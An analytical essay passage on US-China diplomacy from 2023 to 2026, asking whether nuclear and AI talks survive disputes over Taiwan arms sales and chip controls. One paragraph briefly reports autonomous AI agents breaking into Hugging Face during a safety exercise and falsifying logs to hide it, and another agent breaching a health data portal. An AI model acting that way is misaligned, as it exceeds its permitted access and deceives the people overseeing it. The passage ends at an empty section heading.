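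The condition is consistent with this if V, the value of the signal, is largely the same for every channel and falls for all of them when the two presidents decide to repair relations. The other terms would then mainly determine which channels return at the first summit and which return at the next. Climate cooperation was ready to return at Bali, but drug cooperation was not, even though fentanyl deaths in the United States were near their peak and Beijing could have made the same quiet gesture there.

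## Arms control talks and the first AI talks, 2023 and 2024

As relations improved around the Woodside summit, the two countries also opened talks on nuclear arms control and on AI. Neither was on the August 2022 list, because neither was meeting at the time. On 17 July 2024 Beijing put the nuclear talks on hold, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Six weeks later it agreed to a second round of AI talks, but there is no sign that the round took place.

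### One meeting on nuclear weapons

Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, in Washington on 6 November 2023. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, reported that it was the two countries' first meeting on the subject in nearly five years. The Americans wanted China to be more open about its nuclear forces, which the Pentagon expected to grow from about 500 warheads to 1,000 by 2030. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), the officials also discussed export controls, outer space and the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A senior American official told Reuters the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them." At Woodside, Biden and Xi endorsed further consultations,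 but their officials had not set a date.

The Americans had proposed that the two governments notify each other before test launches of strategic missiles, set up a crisis hotline, and agree on ways to avoid dangerous encounters in space. The White House was still waiting for an answer in January. On 1 May 2024 the State Department disclosed that China had declined another meeting and had given no substantive response (Hammer 2024, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*). Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, replied that Washington should stop its "megaphone diplomacy" and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them substantially. Liu did not mention Taiwan in the remarks Hammer quotes.

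China made its own proposal, that the United States promise, as China does, never to use nuclear weapons first. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators on 15 May that she knew of a specific Chinese proposal, but that government departments would have to consider it together. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that she also doubted that a no-first-use policy was compatible with China's build-up. The American complaint about China's silence was fair, but the United States had apparently not answered China's proposal either.

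### The hold of 17 July

China cited Taiwan as its reason eleven weeks after the State Department disclosed the refusal. A reporter from China News Service, a state news agency, asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian about American accusations that China was avoiding a new round of talks. Lin said that the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests, and that this had damaged trust and the political atmosphere for talks. China had therefore decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round. He said China would still communicate about international arms control, but the United States "must respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

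That condition is about as vague as the demands of August 2022. Lin did not say whether Washington had to end the arms sales, shrink them or delay the next one.

The Biden administration wanted to keep talks on nuclear risks separate from other disputes, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department accused China of following Russia in refusing arms control talks whenever there were other quarrels with the United States, and said this made an arms race more likely.

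The timing of the sales doesn't fit Lin's explanation very well. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists two packages, worth a total of $375 million, that Washington approved between the November meeting and the end of February. Another two, worth $660 million, followed in June. Lin complained of sales over "the past weeks and months", which best fits the June packages, but the State Department had already disclosed the refusal on 1 May, so those packages cannot have caused it. The earlier packages may have contributed, as may the $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan that Congress approved in April. But Washington had also been arming Taiwan before November 2023, and Sun had gone to Washington anyway.

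### Kulacki's case for other motives

Gregory Kulacki, who runs East Asia work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, doubted within a week that Taiwan was the only reason for the suspension. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), he argues that Lin was also complaining about tariffs, limits on technology, American military activity near China and Washington's description of China as a "strategic competitor". He adds that the November meeting had disappointed both sides, because the Americans had hoped for information about China's arsenal and the Chinese for signs that Washington would give up strategic competition.

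Kulacki's most original evidence comes from an unofficial meeting of nuclear experts in Shanghai in March 2024. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese side. David Santoro, the American organiser, told Reuters that the Chinese participants had promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese side reacted badly to the American message. One Chinese veteran of these meetings told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" and that it was too late to avoid an arms race. The participants' views reached senior officials, and Kulacki thinks it "highly likely" that they influenced the decision to suspend the official talks.

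Kulacki argues persuasively that Beijing had more than one motive, and the refusal before 1 May supports him. He is less convincing when he reads particular grievances into Lin's answer. Besides the arms sales, Lin mentioned things that "severely undermine China's core interests", but Taiwan comes first among those interests, so Lin may have meant only other American dealings with the island. When a Bloomberg reporter asked at the same briefing about new limits on chip sales, Lin condemned them without connecting them to the nuclear talks. The Shanghai account shows that Chinese experts were discouraged, but Kulacki has to infer that the decision-makers knew this and changed their minds because of it.

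Secrecy is another, simpler motive. China had far fewer warheads than the United States, and the Americans mainly wanted to know how many more it would build and why. A government that gains from keeping such things secret loses little by refusing to discuss them. In the suspension condition, L was therefore small, so even a modest wish to protest about Taiwan would have been enough. The arms sales may also have given Beijing a respectable reason to avoid a meeting it didn't want, as they may have done when it declined to host Gates in 2010.

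### Seven hours in Geneva

The two governments agreed at Woodside to bring their experts together to discuss the risks of advanced AI. They met on 14 May 2024, two weeks after the State Department disclosed the nuclear refusal and a day before Jenkins testified about it. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Tarun Chhabra, of the National Security Council, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy for new technologies, led a delegation from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the Foreign Ministry, the ministries for science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Both lists come from the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*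 (2024). According to China Daily, the Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

According to the official summaries, the two sides explained how they handled AI risks, but the accounts otherwise differ. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance and protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI. It objected mainly to export controls, which limit Chinese access to the advanced chips needed to train and run large models.

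Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that the Americans had arrived with high hopes and were soon disappointed. They said the Chinese officials treated the danger of humans losing control of AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap".

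Their suspicion was understandable. Washington was restricting the chips that Chinese companies needed to catch up while asking Beijing to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, and a Chinese official could see both as ways of holding China back. The American answer is that a dangerous model can cause harm in either country, whoever built it, so the two governments have reason to discuss it even while they compete. The American argument is stronger on the merits, but it does little to reassure someone who believes the other side is using safety as a pretext.

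Former officials also disagree about whether the Chinese delegation meant what it said. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials really found such risks abstract, because China was more interested in using AI across its economy than in building a machine that could match people at every intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that they were so uninterested or unaware of the risks, since Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. Better evidence of danger could bring the two sides closer if Sullivan is right. But if Remler is right, the Chinese delegation may have turned to export controls as a bargaining tactic, and more evidence would not change that.

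American commentators tend to blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also describe a mismatch. Yang's job fits this account, but Chhabra and Center held policy posts too, and Beijing did send officials from its science and industry ministries. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and so was a suitable audience for Chinese complaints about them. The mismatch was probably real, but the delegations would have disagreed about chips even with more engineers present.

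### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi got further in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Their statement was narrower than some later accounts suggest. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the whole system for detecting an attack, advising leaders and passing on their orders. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, which leaves room for AI in early warning or planning.

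MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement. Each government wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons and would have done so whatever the other did. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Sullivan thinks it mattered more. He writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and partly because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies and Beijing had to be willing to differ from Russia. Sullivan was one of the officials responsible, so he has a reason to rate the result highly. But a year of work on a sentence that required no concessions from either side does show how difficult it would be to agree on something that required them.

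At Lima, Beijing endorsed a sentence about nuclear weapons even though it had put the nuclear consultations on hold four months earlier and told Washington to respect its core interests first. Washington had since announced nearly $2 billion in new arms sales to Taiwan, and less than a week after Lima, China's defence minister refused to meet Austin. The hold therefore applied to a particular set of consultations, and Beijing was willing to set it aside when the two presidents wanted something to announce.

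### The second round

Sullivan visited Beijing from 27 to 29 August 2024 and met Wang Yi. They agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, according to the Chinese summary translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. At the same meeting, Wang told the United States to stop arming Taiwan and to end its "economic and technological suppression" of China.

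American officials were slightly more cautious about the AI talks. The White House summary, *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (The American Presidency Project, 2024), mentions next steps on AI safety but no second round. Sullivan told reporters that he and his hosts had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (The American Presidency Project, *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China*, 2024). Neither government named a date. China Daily said the round would take place "at an appropriate time" and used the same phrase for the theater commanders' call. The commanders spoke twelve days later, but the AI delegations do not seem to have met again.

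The evidence for that is indirect but fairly good. In a 2026 look back at the administration's AI diplomacy, Sullivan described no official AI talks other than those in Geneva and Lima. Reports in July 2026 described talks planned for that September as the first official AI dialogue under Trump (Quartz, 2026), which rules out a round in 2025.

Participants have said much more about the Geneva talks than about why no further talks followed. Sullivan's account covers only the handover to the next administration. He says he told Trump's incoming team that they should pick up the dialogue, but that "they didn't seem particularly interested in it". No participant appears to have explained publicly what happened between the end of August and January.

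### Taiwan, chips or the election

Beijing had just halted the nuclear talks over Taiwan, so it may have let the AI round lapse for the same reason. The large arms sales of October 2024 came at about the time officials would have been preparing for the round. But Beijing had agreed to the round after putting the nuclear talks on hold, and no Chinese official is known to have linked the AI talks to Taiwan. There had also been many earlier arms sales. A Phoenix TV reporter told Sullivan in August that the Biden administration had already announced fifteen. Beijing's silence doesn't rule out Taiwan as the reason, because it had also turned down the nuclear meeting some time before it publicly blamed Taiwan.

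The evidence that chips mattered is better, since they had dominated the only round. Singer writes that in 2024 Washington rejected "chips for safety", meaning looser export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. Sullivan and Wang argued about technology restrictions again in August and did not agree. American officials may not have wanted another day of complaints about export controls, and Chinese officials may have seen no point in returning without something to gain. Still, Beijing agreed to a second round despite the dispute, and that round would at least have given it another chance to object to the controls.

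If China refused AI talks over chip controls, that would also differ from linking the talks to Taiwan. Chips are part of how countries compete in AI, so the talks would have failed over their own subject, as the cyber working group did in 2014. Washington can keep export controls off the agenda, but Chinese officials will still have them in mind.

Sullivan's visit took place about ten weeks before the election and less than five months before Biden left office, which left little time for a second round of AI talks. He said Chinese officials recognised that elections and transitions were sensitive periods, although he also said they had not discussed the race. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. Beijing may have seen little value in meeting again with officials who would soon leave office.

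Officials still met through several of the restored military and climate channels between September and November. A second round of AI talks would have been possible if both governments had wanted it enough.

The Trump team's lack of interest is the best explanation for the absence of talks in 2025. Sullivan has an obvious reason to blame his successors, but others describe the same attitude. Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, and that many of them saw AI as a race that the winner would dominate. This cannot explain the lack of a meeting in autumn 2024, when Biden's officials were still in charge. Most likely, the chip dispute made that meeting unattractive, and the little time left gave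 both sides an excuse not to arrange it. A link to Taiwan is also possible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other explanations.

### Comparing the two channels

The table lists the two channels alongside Washington's main steps to arm Taiwan. The 2024 amounts include both the sales and money for weapons from one act of Congress.

| Month | Nuclear arms control | AI | Arms and military aid for Taiwan |
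|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Officials meet in Washington | Presidents agree on expert talks | – |
| December 2023 | – | – | Military electronics, $300 million |
| February 2024 | – | – | Military electronics, $75 million |
| April 2024 | – | – | Congress provides $2 billion in military financing |
| May 2024 | Washington discloses China's refusal | Officials meet in Geneva | – |
| June 2024 | – | – | Aircraft parts, $300 million; drones and loitering munitions, $360 million |
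| July 2024 | Beijing puts talks on hold | – | – |
| August 2024 | – | Both sides discuss a second round | – |
| October 2024 | – | – | Radars and air defence systems, up to $1.99 billion |
| November 2024 | – | Presidents issue the Lima statement | – |

In 2024, Beijing held talks on AI but refused nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. It did not automatically make every dialogue depend on Taiwan, even on a subject as new and politically sensitive as AI. The comparison supports no broader conclusion, partly because the nuclear talks were the exception. The defence policy talks, the maritime meetings and the climate working group all met that year despite the arms sales, so nothing suggests that Beijing gave AI special protection.

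The nuclear talks also started with a demand that Beijing disliked, since American officials had long pressed China to disclose more about its arsenal and it had long refused. The AI talks were new and gave Chinese officials a place to complain about export controls. If they had required China to open its AI laboratories to American inspectors, Beijing might have treated them much as it treated the nuclear talks.

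If Kulacki is right that Beijing had other reasons to avoid the nuclear talks and that Taiwan was partly a pretext, the Geneva meeting is weak evidence about whether AI talks can survive a dispute over Taiwan, because Taiwan had not really decided the fate of the nuclear talks either. If he is wrong and the arms sales were decisive, the meeting is more encouraging, since Beijing kept the AI channel open while the same sales led it to close the nuclear one.

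Arms sales to Taiwan are a milder test than a visit like Pelosi's of whether Beijing would suspend AI talks. The AI channel had met only once and had no second meeting scheduled, so Beijing never had to choose publicly between attending and cancelling. A single meeting in a year without a major Taiwan crisis cannot show that Beijing would keep AI talks separate from other disputes.

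## Taiwan arms sales and the new AI dialogue, 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration approved $11.1 billion of weapons for Taiwan, the largest American arms sale to the island so far. Trump then put a second package, worth about $14 billion, on hold. Nine months after the December approval, he and Xi agreed to set up a new dialogue on AI. Because Washington was holding back weapons that Beijing did not want Taiwan to have, the agreement is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat AI talks after another large sale.

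### The visit Beijing would not approve

王 (2026) recalls in *美媒：美国防部副部长“执着于访华”，都尚未成功* that after the December sale, China's Foreign Ministry promised strong measures to defend the country's sovereignty. In one modest response, China cancelled a round of discussions about a possible trip to Beijing by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Mint.

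By the spring the two sides were discussing a summer visit. In mid-May 2026 Trump went to Beijing for a summit with Xi, along with Pete Hegseth, the first US defence secretary to visit China since 2018. The following week the Financial Times reported that China had signalled it could not approve Colby's trip until Trump decided what to do about the $14 billion package.

That report relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the Pentagon declined to comment on what it called "potential travel".

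Politico offered other explanations on 6 August, when Colby still had no invitation. Its report, which 王 relayed in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, also drew partly on unnamed Americans. They said Colby had pushed hard for the trip and wanted to give a speech at a Chinese university. One of them doubted Beijing would host a senior official just to be lectured. Colby had helped write the defence strategy of Trump's first term, which ranked China as the greatest threat to the United States. Protocol may also have been an obstacle, because no Pentagon policy chief had visited Beijing alone in recent years. Hegseth, too, seemed unsure the trip would be useful.

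The arms package probably mattered. Beijing had already broken off discussions of the visit after one sale, and when Politico asked about Colby, the Chinese embassy stressed its opposition to arms sales. But Beijing would have lost little by turning away a critic anyway, so the arms sales may have been partly a pretext, as with Gates in 2010.

This refusal was more specific than the demands of August 2022. Beijing was reportedly waiting for a single decision by Trump, and it would know when he had made it. Formally, it asked only that he decide on the arms sale, but it was unlikely to invite Colby if Trump approved the sale, so the message was presumably that Trump should delay or cancel it.

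Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told the Financial Times that Colby could have used the trip to open discussions on military uses of AI and on how the two armed forces communicate in a crisis. If she is right, and if Colby would have raised AI, a dispute over Taiwan arms did hold up some AI talks in 2026, but only on the military side.

Other military contacts continued. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), a US defence official said that Hegseth and Colby dealt regularly with their Chinese counterparts, and in September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. As in Laos in 2024, Beijing was refusing one visible meeting while keeping others.

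### Trump's negotiating chip

The $14 billion package includes Patriot interceptors and NASAMS, a ground-based air defence system. The administration had planned to notify Congress of the package in February 2026 but delayed after Beijing objected, according to the Financial Times. After the May summit, Trump told Fox News that he was holding the weapons "in abeyance" and called them a "very good negotiating chip".

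Zack Cooper, of the American Enterprise Institute, told the newspaper he expected Beijing to use visits by Colby or Hegseth to get the package delayed, divided or reduced. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, also told the newspaper he thought Beijing knew that Trump would not end arms sales. He believed Beijing wanted only to avoid an announcement before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, because that would have embarrassed Xi.

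The delay lasted longer than Wilder's explanation would suggest. On 4 August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in Congress, said that he expected Trump to submit the package soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). But ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported that the weapons were still on hold on 29 September, after Xi had gone home. By early November officials in Taipei thought the package might be delayed until 2027, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*.

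In the latest account, from mid-November, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said the timing was "very much up to" Trump. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* also quoted him as saying that approval could be just a matter of time, in one package or several smaller ones. Ronan Fu, of Taiwan's Academia Sinica, expected the total to stay about the same if the package was split. Beijing had therefore obtained a delay, and the package might be split, but there was no sign that the total would be reduced.

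It is uncertain how much of the delay Beijing caused. Its refusal to host Colby cannot have started the delay, since the administration had already missed its February date. Trump was also due to meet Xi four times in 2026, which gave him a reason to avoid a quarrel for most of the year. Chen said that Washington also had to take the war in the Middle East into account. Bush and Obama had held back Taiwan sales too, but neither publicly described the sales as something to bargain with.

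Trump's remark is hard to reconcile with Reagan's assurance to Taiwan that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. A president could delay a sale without breaking the letter of that assurance. But if the weapons are a bargaining chip, Trump has to let Beijing know what he might exchange them for, and it is difficult to see how he could do that without discussing the sale.

This is an incomplete form of linkage by Washington, because Trump did not say what he wanted from China in return. Neither Beijing nor Taiwan could know what would lead him to cancel the package or release it. The delay mainly hurt Taiwan, which says it needs the weapons urgently.

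The fentanyl tariffs of 2025 were a clearer case. Washington made trade depend on tighter Chinese drug controls, much as Beijing had made drug cooperation depend on Taiwan. Trump's demand was specific enough for China to meet and for Washington to check. It is not clear that linkage was the best way to get those controls, though, since China went on restricting chemicals after the tariffs had ended.

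American officials can still argue that safety channels should be treated differently from other leverage, because cancelling a safety meeting might stop two governments from warning each other of danger, while a tariff or a delayed arms sale does not. This is a good argument, but it is a weaker position than the one Blinken took in August 2022, because Washington now also bargains over one issue to get results on another.

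### AI returns to the agenda

The US government still showed little interest in AI talks with China in May 2026, but by July the two governments were planning a session for September.

Events that summer gave the two sides something practical to discuss. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The agents, programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions, ran on models made by the American company OpenAI. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases.

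Neither case involved China, but a similar one could. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents into its sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction". When the 2023 balloon posed a similar problem, China's defence minister refused Washington's call.

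Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, at economic and trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in the headline but gives it only one sentence in the text, at the end. Bessent used the meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

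Trump and Xi approved the result in Washington a few days later. The White House published its account on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. The table uses the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
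| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence". AI researchers usually keep that term for machines far more capable than people, so the American title makes the dialogue sound narrower and more alarming than it is. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese passage on the dialogue does not use it.

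The two passages nearly match in substance. The agreement commits the governments to exchange views and set up a channel, and neither passage mentions Taiwan or chips. Both also leave out most of what the channel would need to work. The White House gave no starting date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

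Beijing publicly welcomed the dialogue. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called talks with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone. According to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), he added that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, which the Chinese delegation had also said in Geneva in 2024. Trump was warier, saying at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

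### A dialogue inside the economic talks

Diplomats and White House staff led the Geneva talks, but economic officials run the new dialogue. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that names no source for this, He Lifeng and Bessent co-chaired the September exchange, and their teams have prepared the next one within the same economic and trade talks. Xinhua's account of the New York meeting supports the claim that the two co-chaired the September exchange.

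The Chinese Foreign Ministry appeared to treat the AI dialogue as another department's responsibility. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

This arrangement has clear advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent both outrank the officials who met in Geneva, and they already meet for other reasons, so neither side has to arrange a separate delegation. The economic talks also matter to both governments. At the September summit, the two sides set up the boards on trade and investment planned at the May summit and agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. Beijing also left trade and investment off its list of suspended contacts in August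 2022.

But the economic talks have their own disputes. In early November, Greer pressed He by video to keep China's earlier promises on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, and China complained about American trade restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). The trade truce between the two countries was due to expire on 10 January 2027. A breakdown over tariffs or minerals could end the AI dialogue too, even without a dispute over Taiwan.

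The Commerce Department, not the Treasury, runs the export controls on chips, which dominated the Geneva meeting. Bessent has acknowledged differences with Commerce's head, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. Bessent cannot loosen the controls on his own. That may help keep chips from taking over the meetings, or it may give Chinese officials who want looser controls less reason to attend.

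The two sides' plans for the next exchange only partly overlapped. Bessent set out the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned protocols for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

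Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gives an indication of Chinese thinking. It quoted unnamed people on the Chinese negotiating side as saying that time had been very short in September and that they planned to take up specific issues in November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* then proposed three issues. It said the two governments should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should also settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Finally, they should give other countries more of a say.

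The account only suggested these measures, and Beijing may not have adopted them. But the second is more demanding than anything Bessent described in public, because it includes consequences for failing to report. It also contradicts the idea, common among Americans after Geneva, that China treats loss of control as an academic matter. Writers close to the Chinese state were by then discussing it as a practical problem of who reports what, and when. The summer's incidents may have changed some minds, or Chinese officials may have been more worried all along than they showed in 2024.

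### Chip restrictions three days before a summit

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including computing power that Chinese organisations can rent from data centres outside China. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen three days later, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beijing also called the accusations in a spying scandal around Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, "groundless".

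On the same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning about another irritant, an agreement between the United States and nine other countries on AI supply chains. She said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups. But when asked whether the agreement would affect the summit, she said only that the two sides were staying in contact about the meeting, according to 曾 (2026) in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

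The summit went ahead on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Xi had met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi spoke of managing differences and that Trump said the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

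Beijing therefore did not cancel a presidential meeting over chips, but this was an easy test, because China was hosting the APEC gathering and Xi wanted to show that he could manage relations with Washington. Calling off his meeting with the American president would have spoiled his own event. In the suspension condition, L was very large, so even a strong wish to protest would not have been enough. Beijing would lose much less by postponing a session between officials, with no host city or cameras. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to keep testing relations after the summit.

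The leaders put the chip dispute aside for an hour in Shenzhen, but that does not show that Bessent and He could do so for a full day of talks on AI. The officials in Geneva had not managed to.

### What the leaders agreed about military AI

The main news on AI from Shenzhen came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

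VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese state media account from Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version but more general, since it does not mention armed forces.

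Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently, saying at one point that it covered "any military decisions" and at another that it meant "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the second might require only that a general approve an invasion, a decision no government is likely to leave to a machine anyway.

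The Lima statement of November 2024 covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but both governments had endorsed its wording. If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders went further in Shenzhen, but there is much less to hold either of them to what they agreed. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that officials need to define which decisions people must make. Without such limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

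### A date, and a channel without a telephone number

On 21 November, before there was an official announcement to quote, the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed the November session for 27 November. That date fits both "by November" and "in November", but the plan comes from one outlet, which gave no source, and the report doesn't show that the meeting took place.

Sources differ on how many times the dialogue has met. In a CCTV headline of 24 September, linked from the Yuyuan Tantian article, China's Commerce Ministry calls the New York exchange the two sides' first dialogue on AI, which leaves out Geneva. Two weeks later the reporter at the Foreign Ministry was still asking about a first meeting, and Mao Ning did not correct him. If the New York exchange counts, the dialogue had met once by 21 November, as one item in a day of trade talks.

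Both governments said in September that they had agreed to establish the incident channel, and Bessent repeated this on 10 November, but there is no evidence that it had begun to operate. A mid-November report by the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, described it as an idea that the presidents would try to bring "closer to fruition" in Shenzhen. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP consulted, thought the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end".

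Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments can warn each other about serious AI incidents, each needs domestic rules that make large AI companies report such incidents to it. The governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and each probably needs technical staff to judge. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should be reported quickly to both leaders.

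Sisson's distinction matters because governments have different incentives in the two kinds of incident. A government whose laboratory has lost control of an agent has good reason to warn the other side, since silence could make the accident look like an attack, while a government that has launched an attack has strong reason to stay silent or call it an accident. The government receiving a report of an accident will not know at first whether it is true, so the channel will be useful only if the recipient has some way to check, such as logs from the company concerned. Companies and governments may be reluctant to share those logs with a rival, and Triolo thought that the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

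## Whether AI safety talks would be suspended in a Taiwan crisis

A dispute over Taiwan could have stopped the new AI dialogue before the two presidents announced it. On 12 September 2026, Japan's Kyodo news agency reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had told Washington it would cancel that month's meeting between Xi and Trump if the United States first approved new arms for Taiwan (Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*). A Chinese-language version on the Taiwanese site Newtalk added that a framework for AI safety talks would probably be a leading item at the summit. Trump approved no arms, Xi came to Washington, and the two governments announced the dialogue.

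If the sources were right, Beijing was linking issues at the highest level, and discussion of AI would have suffered along with the rest of the agenda. But Washington never tested the threat, so outsiders can't tell whether Beijing meant it. One of Kyodo's sources also said that China "is not hindering dialogue with the United States".

### Why Beijing might halt the talks

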